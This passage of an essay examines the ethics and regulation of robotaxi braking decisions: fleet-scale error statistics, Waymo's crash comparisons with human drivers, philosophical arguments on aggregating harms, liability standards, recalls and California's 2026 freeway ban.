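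The November article mainly covered another NHTSA inquiry, into Waymos that passed school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had fixed the problem. In Austin, one car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. That case involved no moral dilemma either, since the car only had to keep waiting.

### When the choices run out

The running example is most like a trolley problem if the car first detects the shape at 25 metres and classifies it as almost certainly a child. The car must then either brake hard, causing the van to run into the car, or drive on and probably kill the child. Either choice is likely to hurt someone, and the car can predict fairly well who that will be.

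Even then, the car should brake. The van would hit it while going about 14 mph faster, which is much less likely to kill an adult in a seatbelt than a 30 mph impact is to kill a small child. Reaching this conclusion doesn't require a theory of trolley cases.

The choice is harder if the vehicle behind is a motorcycle instead of a van. The rider could easily die, so either choice might kill someone. The trolley literature can help here because it covers whether it matters how a death comes about. If the car drives on, it hits the child itself, whereas if it brakes, the rider hits the car, perhaps after following too closely. Many people would count this difference as a reason to brake even if the chances of death were equal.

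That reason weakens as the car becomes less sure that the shape is a child. Suppose hard braking has a 10% chance of killing the rider, and driving on would certainly kill a child but do no harm if the shape is a sack. If both lives count equally, the car should brake hard only when the probability of a child is above 10%. A 1% chance was enough to justify hard braking in average traffic, but here the car should slow only as firmly as is safe for the rider and keep looking.

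## Rare mistakes across millions of trips

A one-in-a-million chance of a mistake hardly matters on a single trip, but across a fleet running the same software it leads to a fairly predictable number of mistakes. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, cites state data showing that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. By February 2026, the company had given more than 20 million rides across all its cities, according to Hong (2026) in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*. A one-in-a-million error would already have happened about 20 times over that many rides.

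The table applies two invented error rates to the California rides and to a future fleet that gives ten million rides a day, roughly 200 times as many. The last row uses Cruise's rate of one injury crash for every 1,908 hard stops.

| | California, September 2026 | Ten million rides a day |
|---|---|---|
| Error once per million rides | 1.5 a month | 10 a day |
| Needless hard stop once per 1,000 rides | 1,529 a month | 10,000 a day |
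| Injury crashes from those stops | 0.8 a month | 5 a day |

A passenger who took two rides a day would feel a needless hard stop only about once every 16 months and might well think the car drove smoothly, even though the larger fleet would be injuring people every day.

Miles are a better unit than rides for measuring the risk to a child in the road, because cars without riders can also hit people, as one did in Santa Monica. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California for 4.08 million rides, about 8.2 miles per ride. According to Hubbard, 47.9% of those miles had no rider aboard.

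### What a clean record proves

If a fleet has chance *r* of making a certain kind of mistake in each trial, and the trials are independent, its chance of completing *n* trials without that mistake is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. For small *r*, this is close to *e*⁻ʳⁿ, which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. A fleet with a rate above 3/*n* would therefore make at least one mistake in *n* trials more than 95% of the time. When a fleet has made none, statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound on its rate, though the true rate may be far lower.

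Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. In late October, the chief executive of its parent company, Alphabet, said the total was above 300 million, according to a Chinese news report, 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). If one kind of mistake had never happened in 300 million miles, its rate would almost certainly be below one per 100 million miles. But if the fleet gave ten million rides a day, at 8.2 miles per ride, it would drive about 82 million miles a day. A mistake that happened once per 100 million miles would occur almost 300 times a year.

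Evidence about crashes of all kinds builds up quickly. California counts any contact, however slight, and Waymo reported 201 collisions there in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, down from about ten per million the quarter before. A change of that size shows up within months.

A crash in which the software mistakes a child for an object is far rarer. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this has ever happened with a Waymo, because companies publish little about how their cars classified things before a crash. Even a perfect record would be weaker evidence than the mileage suggests, since very few miles include a small child standing or crouching in the lane. If a car met one every million miles, 300 million miles would provide 300 trials, and finishing them without a miss would put the upper bound on the miss rate at 1%. If it met one every ten million miles, there would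 be only 30 trials, and the bound would be 10%. In the earlier worked example, a 10% miss rate is too high to justify driving on past a shape the classifier labels harmless.

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the chance of failure stays the same. Waymo has changed its software, vehicles and cities, so its older miles are weaker evidence about its current cars. A mistake can also be absent from the crash records, because a child the car misidentifies may step back onto the pavement in time. Staged tests with realistic dummies could supply relevant trials much faster than ordinary driving.

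### Comparisons with human drivers

Waymo's researchers compared its crashes over the 271.3 million miles with an estimate of how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance. They based the estimate on police crash records and mileage from the counties where Waymo operates, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. They also raised the injury crash figures for human drivers to allow for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. The Waymo figures include crashes regardless of fault.

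| Crashes with an injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | about 1,020 | about 180 | −82% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Between vehicles, front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Seven pedestrian crashes are few enough that chance could have noticeably affected the count. The long-run average over that distance could plausibly be anywhere from about three to 14, which would put the reduction between 85% and 97%. At ten million rides a day, Waymo's rate would mean about two pedestrian injury crashes a day, compared with about 28 for average human drivers.

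The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is funded by American insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars and human drivers in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only the crashes that a person would typically have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% below the rate for human drivers in the same places. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. That agreement is encouraging because IIHS judged the crashes itself, although it had to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

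The results varied between cities. The crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. Waymo reports a 90% reduction for San Francisco. The two figures are compatible because Waymo counted crashes with injuries and included later years, but the gap shows how much the result depends on which crashes a study counts. The 93% figure for pedestrians comes from Waymo alone, though its methods have passed peer review and other researchers can repeat the calculation from public data.

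The comparisons also provide a human benchmark for judging phantom braking, which Uber's records of rear-end crashes lacked. *Rise of the machines*, the IIHS study, found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymos 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars. If Waymos constantly braked hard for nothing, they would probably be rear-ended more often than human-driven cars.

Waymo's improvement is still smallest for front-to-rear crashes, which make up almost half of its injury crashes. A careful car may be unable to do much about the driver behind it, or some needless braking may be cancelling part of the benefit. Waymo could settle this by publishing how often its cars brake hard and what they brake for.

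These figures compare Waymo's cars with an average that includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so they don't show that a Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person. Waymo argues that this comparison measures the effect on today's roads, and that nobody knows how many miles attentive drivers cover. But someone choosing between a Waymo and a lift from a careful friend needs a different comparison. Waymo's researchers also couldn't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night.

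The results may not hold on other roads or for other companies. The IIHS study left out freeways, and its authors warned against broad conclusions about all self-driving systems (Auto Service World). Analysts also point out that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

### What an average can hide

Waymo's comparison doesn't separate pedestrians by age. Suppose that ten of the 93 pedestrian crashes expected from human drivers would have injured a child, and that all seven of Waymo's pedestrian crashes did. The reduction would be 93% for pedestrians overall but only 30% for children. This is unlikely, but the published figures don't rule it out. The detectors that Li, Chen and colleagues tested did miss children more often than adults, a difference that an overall detection rate would not show.

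Software can also fail where people rarely do. Human drivers mostly hit pedestrians because they are going too fast, looking elsewhere or drunk. Few would look straight at a crouching child in daylight and mistake the child for a paper sack. A fleet could prevent nearly all the ordinary crashes and have an excellent average crash rate, yet still cause a few crashes that human drivers would rarely cause.

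The victims of those strange crashes would not be the people the fleet had saved. In September 2026, Waymo announced that its cars had spared at least 841 people from injury. That figure is the expected number of crashes minus the actual number, assuming at least one injured person per crash, so nobody can identify the 841 people, while a child hit by a robotaxi would have a name. People may give the crash too much weight for that reason, but the injuries prevented would not comfort the child's parents.

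### Shared faults and shared repairs

Cars that run the same software share the same weaknesses, such as the fault behind the Phoenix pole crash, while human drivers' weaknesses vary from person to person. Sharing a fault doesn't by itself change how many mistakes to expect, but it does change who is harmed by them.

A self-driving car's software might mistake a toddler in a padded winter suit for a bin bag. If one human driver fails to notice the toddler, the next probably will, but robotaxis running the same software may all make the same mistake. The toddler would then be at risk on every walk, even if a child in a different coat faced almost no risk.

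A problem can also affect many cars at once. According to Hubbard, Waymo's cars in California stopped for remote help 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, an average of 1.2 times a minute. A team can easily plan for that average, but a power cut that leaves hundreds of cars needing help at the same time is harder to plan for. At ten million rides a day, the same rate per ride would produce about 280 requests a minute under normal conditions.

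Shared software lets a repair reach every car. A person who nearly hits a child becomes a more careful driver, but other drivers learn nothing from it. Every Waymo car had the software repairs for utility poles 16 days after the Phoenix crash.

A company with a larger fleet finds faults sooner, but its cars also do harm sooner. A mistake that happens once per 100 million miles would occur about every nine months at Waymo's recent mileage in California, and about every 29 hours at ten million rides a day. At that higher rate, the mistake would happen roughly 13 more times before the repair was finished if the repair again took 16 days, unless the company kept its cars away from the places where the fault mattered. A company can quickly restrict where its whole fleet drives. In 2026, for example, Waymo halted freeway driving for more than two months.

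Repairs don't always work, as Waymo found when it tried to fix how its cars respond to stopped school buses. A bad update can also give every car a new fault overnight. Installing an update in a few cars first limits that danger but leaves the old fault in the rest for longer.

### The long tail

Fixing faults one at a time works well only if there aren't too many kinds. Engineers use the term "long tail" for the many situations that are each very rare but together fairly common, such as a child dressed as a cardboard robot or a mattress sliding across the road. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that improving how a fleet handles situations it has already met may not make it safe enough, because it may keep meeting new ones.

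Suppose, for example, that unusual situations cause one dangerous mistake per million miles. If only ten kinds of situation are responsible, each causes a mistake once per ten million miles. In 300 million miles, the fleet will make about 30 mistakes of each kind, and engineers can then fix all ten. If 10,000 kinds are responsible, each causes a mistake only once per ten billion miles. The fleet will still make about 300 mistakes in 300 million miles, but nearly all will be of different kinds, so fixing every kind that appeared will remove only about 3% of the danger.

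A company can estimate from its own records how likely its next mistake is to be of a new kind. Under a statistical method called the Good–Turing estimate, that chance is roughly the share of past mistakes whose kind has come up only once. That share would be close to zero if there were ten kinds of mistake, and about 97% if there were 10,000.

Koopman's argument is most convincing against fixing rare cases one by one. A general improvement can handle thousands of kinds of object at once, since a car that reliably stops for any solid thing in its lane needs no separate training on mattresses. But that rule doesn't cover smoke or a child at the kerb. People also keep bringing new things onto the road, so the set of rare cases keeps changing.

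### Can many jolts outweigh one death?

The number of trips also raises an ethical question about the braking threshold. In an imaginary city of a million people, lowering the threshold would cause ten million extra hard stops and save one child's life each year. For simplicity, each stop gives one person an unpleasant jolt and does no other harm. Should the designer lower the threshold?

A planner who adds up all the harms has to put a dollar value on each jolt. At $1 each, the jolts cost $10 million a year, slightly more than the $9.4 million at which the US government values a statistical life, so the threshold should stay where it is. At 50 cents each, they cost only $5 million a year, so the threshold should be lower.

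Many people find it outrageous that jolts could outweigh a child's life at any price. The philosopher Alastair Norcross defended that kind of conclusion in *Comparing Harms* (1997), using headaches as the small harm. One of the arguments runs roughly as follows:

1. One death is less bad than a slightly smaller harm, such as a terrible permanent injury, to a large enough number of people.
2. That harm to all those people is less bad than a slightly smaller one to a much larger number, and so on down to mild headaches.
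3. If one outcome is worse than a second, and the second is worse than a third, the first is worse than the third.
4. So enough mild headaches are worse than one death.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion must either give up the third premise or say at which step in the chain the number of people harmed stops mattering, and both are hard to do. Norcross also pointed to speed limits. A lower national limit would save lives and mostly just make travel less convenient, yet few people think it is wrong to keep the higher one. On this view, the designer who sets the braking threshold makes the same sort of choice, and avoiding enough jolts would justify accepting the death.

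T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) contains a famous case on the other side. Jones is trapped under equipment in the transmitter room of a television station and is getting very painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes, and the match won't end for another hour. Scanlon thought we should rescue Jones immediately, however many people are watching. In Scanlon's theory, a principle must be one that nobody could reasonably reject, and each person can object only on their own behalf. No viewer's complaint about missing 15 minutes of football is nearly as strong as Jones's, and the viewers can't add theirs together.

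In the invented city, lowering the threshold would give each person an average of ten extra jolts a year. Nobody's complaint about that is as serious as a child's complaint about being killed. If the two complaints can be compared directly, the designer should lower the threshold, even if a thousand times as many people were jolted as often. Scanlon does let numbers matter when harms are similarly serious, so if the extra stops also killed two motorcyclists a year, the designer could keep the higher threshold to protect them.

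Hard stops sometimes injure or kill people, so the dispute over jolts matters less than it seems to. In the earlier example, a hard stop in average traffic does $94 of harm, so adding $1 for a jolt raises the threshold by only about 1%. If the road behind is empty, a hard stop might do only 94 cents of harm. Adding the jolt then roughly doubles the total, and the threshold rises from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 5 million. Norcross and Scanlon would therefore disagree mostly about cars with nobody close behind them, where braking is safest.

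### Objecting to the risk or to the harm

Jones is already trapped, but when a designer sets a threshold, nobody knows which child will die because of it. Philosophers who share Scanlon's general approach disagree about what that child may object to. Some say people may object only to the risk they face beforehand, which is tiny, while others say the child who dies may object to the death itself.

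Johann Frick defends the first view in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). In one of Frick's cases, a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. With the second vaccine, about 1,000 children will probably die, and each death is worse than a paralysed leg. Yet it offers every child better prospects, so Frick thinks choosing it can be justified to each of them.

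If everyone in the invented city shared the risks equally, the higher threshold would give each person a one-in-a-million chance of death a year, worth $9.40 at the government's figure, and spare them ten jolts, worth $10 in total, so nobody would have much to complain about. But the risk isn't shared equally. Suppose 100,000 of the city's people are young children, who face all the danger from the higher threshold, and the other 900,000 get all the jolts from the lower one. Each child then faces a 1-in-100,000 chance of death a year, worth $94, while each of the others would get about 11 jolts, worth $11 in total. A child has a much stronger objection to the higher threshold than anyone else has to the lower one, so Frick's approach favours the lower threshold, although the simple sum slightly favoured the higher one.

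Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve argued in 2013 that people should, where they can, decide as they would with full information. The designer in the invented city doesn't know which child will die, but knows that about one a year will. If the designer learned the child's name, they would be in much the same position as the people deciding whether to rescue Jones. It seems odd that not knowing the name should make the death acceptable.

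That argument is stronger for a fleet than for one car, because a large enough fleet will almost certainly kill a child, while a single car probably never will. But if the designer may never accept one death to spare many people a small harm, ordinary driving is hard to justify too, since some children die so that other people can get to work faster. Looking at risks beforehand is a more practical way to set a threshold, as long as the designer works out the risk to children separately.

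Frick also argues that a good prospect at the start isn't enough to justify a policy that works in stages. The policy has to be justifiable to each person at every stage, given what people know by then. Everyone might stand to gain from a lottery that picks one person for a deadly medical experiment, but that wouldn't make it right to force the loser to take part. A fleet reaches a new stage when its engineers discover a fault. Until they find, say, that the software misreads children in wheelchairs, they may reasonably believe that the risk to every child is tiny. Once they know, they can no longer tell the parents of a child in a wheelchair that the risk is tiny, however good the fleet's average is.

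## Who answers for a setting chosen in advance?

Suppose a robotaxi's software takes a crouching child for a paper sack, and the car drives on and injures the child. Nobody in the car made a mistake, because nobody in the car was driving. A human driver in the same place might have had a second to react, and most people would make allowances for that, but the company had months to prepare. This contrast suggests an argument that the company has more to answer for:

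1. Engineers choose the car's settings calmly and beforehand.
2. They can foresee that a setting will sometimes fail.
3. So its failures are foreseen costs of a choice.
4. A startled driver makes no such choice.
5. So the company has more to answer for than the driver.

Emmons (2020) draws a similar contrast in *The Reasonable Robot Standard* and asks whether a death that follows from programmed responses would be premeditated. A death that follows from a braking threshold would not be. Engineers who set the threshold at 1 in 100,000 can foresee that the car will occasionally hit a child it classified as almost certainly a sack, but they neither want this nor benefit from it.

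Emmons also cites *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case from 1837 in which a man stacked hay in a way likely to start a fire and ignored his neighbours' warnings. The court held him liable because a prudent person would have acted differently. Like the company, he made his choice calmly and in advance. But he could have stacked the hay safely, whereas every braking threshold puts somebody at risk, either the child in front or the people in the van behind. Foreseeing harm is therefore not enough to make the company guilty, because it also matters whether a better setting was available.

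### Replies to the argument

People who set road rules accept some deaths they can foresee. A council that sets a speed limit of 30 mph instead of 20 knows that someone may die because of it, yet few people call the councillors killers. This comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks foreseeing a death is enough to make a company guilty, but the company still has to justify the braking threshold it chose. Parents can't read that threshold on a sign, complain about it or vote against the people who set it, as they can with a speed limit, and the company has a commercial interest in smooth rides.

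The first premise is also too simple for newer cars. If a single trained model produces the car's plans, engineers may never have chosen a threshold. But they chose the training data, the rewards and the tests, and somebody decided, calmly and in advance, to release the software knowing how it had done in those tests. Hundreds of people may have contributed to that release, which is a reason to hold the company responsible rather than any one engineer.

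The fact that a fleet injures far fewer people than human drivers would is a very good reason to allow it on the road, but the company can't use that fact to justify every setting in the software. Suppose a fleet prevents 100 injuries a year, while a careless threshold causes two that a better one would have avoided without making anyone worse off. The 100 prevented injuries don't justify keeping the worse threshold, though they would justify accepting the two injuries if the only way to avoid them were to take the whole fleet off the road.

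### Blame, payment and repair

A company can answer for the child's injury by taking the blame, by paying, or by explaining what happened and fixing the problem. It may owe one of these without owing the others.

Blame depends on what the company knew and what it could have done. If its engineers tested the software on hundreds of crouching figures, found very few misses and chose a threshold that took everyone's risk into account, the injury might be nobody's fault. If they knew that the software missed a quarter of crouching children and released it anyway to meet a launch date, they would deserve more blame than almost any startled driver. A company that never tests children separately has chosen not to know how often its software misses them, and that ignorance is a poor excuse because researchers have reported since at least 2019 that detectors miss children more often than adults.

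Under strict liability, whoever causes certain kinds of harm must pay for it even if they were careful. Emmons thinks the law on car accidents may move in that direction. If it does, the child's parents wouldn't have to prove what went wrong inside a trained model, and the company could spread the cost over its passengers. If its cars killed a child once per 100 million miles and it paid $9.4 million each time, the cost would be about 77 cents for a typical ride of 8.2 miles.

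Britain passed a law in 2018 that makes the insurer pay when an insured self-driving car causes an accident. The law applies only to vehicles the government has listed as automated, and the list was empty in June 2026, according to Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026).

Strict liability could distort the braking threshold, though. When a van runs into a robotaxi that has braked for a paper sack, the van's driver usually gets the blame. If the company paid for every child its cars hit but not for people hurt in vehicles behind them, its cheapest policy would be to make the cars brake hard for almost anything. It should therefore pay at least part of the cost when a false alarm injures someone in the vehicle behind.

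The duty to explain and repair applies even if the child is only bruised and the family wants no money. The company has to preserve the sensor data and find out whether the software missed the child, used the wrong label or used the wrong severity weight. It then has to tell the family and the regulator what it found, and keep the same failure from hurting another child. The company differs most from a human driver in this duty, because a driver often can't explain much and is responsible for only one car. Waymo told the regulator about the Santa Monica collision the same day and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA's *Investigation* (2026).

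### Three standards for the same mistake

Courts and regulators need some standard for judging the car. One option, which the UK has chosen, is to compare it with a human driver. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The Act also largely protects the person in charge of the car from prosecution for what it does while driving itself, so the company can't easily pass the blame to them.

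The official bodies that advised on the law had also considered two other standards: a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and a car that is safer overall than the average driver. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, explains that a careful driver is a higher standard than an average one. The department decided against anything stricter partly because nobody has defined a stricter standard that regulators could measure. When an earlier government proposed the careful-driver standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

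The department plans to test for careful behaviour, such as anticipating hazards. This is more practical than waiting for crash statistics, but it could count against a car with a sensible braking threshold. Respondents named smooth driving without harsh braking as a sign of a careful driver, but a car that rightly brakes hard for a one-in-100 chance of a child will usually have braked for nothing. The department also reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful driver, the vehicles together will be as safe as careful drivers. That may not follow if they share a fault too rare to appear in the tests.

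Liability under product law depends on whether the car itself was defective. Under a common American test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger and the product was not reasonably safe without it. The family might argue that training the software on more crouching children would have prevented the injury. American negligence law also has a test that closely resembles the braking formula. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand suggested that someone is negligent for not taking a precaution if its burden was less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If the precaution is a hard stop, this is the comparison between *C* and *pL*.

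A "reasonable robot" standard would compare the car with a well-designed automated car. Emmons uses the phrase when arguing for uniform federal rules that minimise injuries, because manufacturers might otherwise put their customers' safety ahead of everyone else's. But if every company's software fails to detect crouching children, a car that does the same is no worse than its rivals. The standard therefore needs a minimum performance requirement that doesn't depend on what the industry currently achieves.

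| Standard | Child in plain view by day | Child in dark clothes at night, clear to lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Careful human driver | Car fails | Car may pass, because a careful driver might also have missed the child |
| Defective product | Car fails if a reasonable alternative design would have stopped | Same test |
| Reasonable robot | Car fails if a well-designed automated car would have stopped | Car probably fails, because lidar works in the dark |

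A regulator could require a car to meet both the human and the robot standards. Parents can reasonably expect a robotaxi to notice what any careful driver would and to use its extra sensors.

The UK's standard is not yet used to decide cases like these. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the government plans to put the principles before Parliament in 2027 (Lightwood, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). The government expects the full system of rules to be ready by late 2027 (Beyond the Vote, *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport*, 2026). The parts of the Act that provide a legal basis for self-driving taxi and bus services are already in effect (Simmons & Simmons, *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*).

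### Recalls and the construction zones

In the US, the duty to repair mostly works through recalls. A company that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA and fix every affected vehicle. For robotaxis, the fix is usually new software, which the company can install without a garage visit. A company can also file a recall before it has a repair. Waymo did this in a 2026 recall over flooded roads. It restricted driving in bad weather as a stopgap, and NHTSA (2026) told it to describe the final repair in an amended report.

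Waymo recalled 3,871 cars in June 2026 because they might drive at speed into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cases in April when cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put some fixes in place. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. As with the utility pole, the label or the weight could have been wrong. Waymo blamed software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

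The repair improved recognition, gave construction zones higher priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Every affected car had the repair by 29 June. In acknowledging the recall, NHTSA (2026) confirmed the details of Waymo's notice but did not confirm that the repair worked.

Mileage alone would not have settled that either. Because the cars share their software, sending a thousand of them safely through one closure would show little more than sending one, and they may still fail at the next closure because its cones are arranged differently. To show with 95% confidence that the cars handle 99% of closures, Waymo would need to test them at about 300 different closures without a failure.

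### California's freeway ban

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, more than four months after the company began returning cars to freeways. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. In a statement to KQED, a DMV spokesperson called their freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*).

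Waymo replied that nobody was hurt on US 101 and that its cars hit nothing (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). That is relevant to how much Waymo should pay, but neither that nor Waymo's good overall record is strong evidence that the next road worker is safe. The DMV could act on this one fault without stopping the rest of the service, because its new rules let it limit where, how fast and in what weather a company's cars drive (California DMV, 2026, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*).

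In the recall, Waymo decided when its repair was ready, but under the ban it must first convince the DMV that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The ban also makes evidence harder to collect, since the cars can't operate on California's freeways without a driver. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. A specialist will normally take over before the car enters a closure, so engineers would have to count those interventions and simulate what the car would have done. Staged closures with varied cone layouts would provide more direct evidence.

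### Did the school-bus repair work?

In December 2025, Waymo recalled cars that could stop for a school bus and then drive on while its lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) that Waymo had already updated the software on 17 November and believed its cars now handled this better than human drivers. But the NTSB is investigating further incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, one involving a bus on a route for children with special needs.

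On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate, noting that most of the incidents it had identified came after the update. This shows that the repair was incomplete, but it may still have helped. If, for example, the cars had illegally passed 20 of 10,000 stopped buses before the update and 40 of 80,000 afterwards, two thirds of the incidents would have come after the update even though the failure rate had fallen by three quarters. NHTSA needs to know how many stopped buses the cars met, and probably only Waymo can tell it.

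Even in that example, 40 failures would be hard to excuse, since a careful driver waits for a stopped school bus. A company could meet the easier standard of being better than human drivers on average while its cars still passed buses with children getting off.

### Should companies publish their settings?

The children most at risk from a company's braking threshold never agreed to it and can't choose which company's cars drive near them. That is a strong reason for the company to publish its settings. Publication might also expose mistakes sooner, such as the damage score that contributed to the pole crash in Phoenix.

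Companies can object to publishing their settings because they are trade secrets and people might exploit them. The second worry is weak for braking thresholds, because anyone can already stop a robotaxi by standing in front of it. A better objection is that a threshold is almost meaningless on its own. Two companies could both publish a threshold of 1 in 100,000, but if one company's software wrongly gives a crouching child a one-in-a-million probability of being a child, its car will drive on. The right threshold also changes with the traffic behind the car.

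Severity weights are easier to understand than a trained model, and people have a legitimate interest in whether a company values some lives less than others. But a jury might punish a company for writing down a number for a child's death, while a rival with a trained model has no such number to show. A law that covered only explicit weights would reward companies for avoiding them. Regulators can avoid this problem by testing the car on a track with different objects in front of it and a vehicle following at various distances, then working out roughly what trade-offs it makes.

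The case for publishing miss rates for children is much stronger, because these rates reveal little about how the software works and would help parents and city officials judge the danger. A company could still make its rate look good by testing only standing children in daylight, so the regulator should set the test conditions and change some scenes each year to keep companies from training for them. It should also require false-alarm rates from the same tests, because a car that brakes for everything would have a low miss rate.

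Regulators are already collecting some of the necessary information. California's new rules require companies to report hard braking and system failures and to prepare a structured argument that their cars are safe. PACTS (2024) describes duties under the UK Act to share safety data, and a planned principle that self-driving cars should not make vulnerable road users worse off. Checking whether the cars meet that principle for children would require separate figures on children. Where a company has severity weights, regulators could inspect them in confidence and publish a finding if any group of people counted for less.
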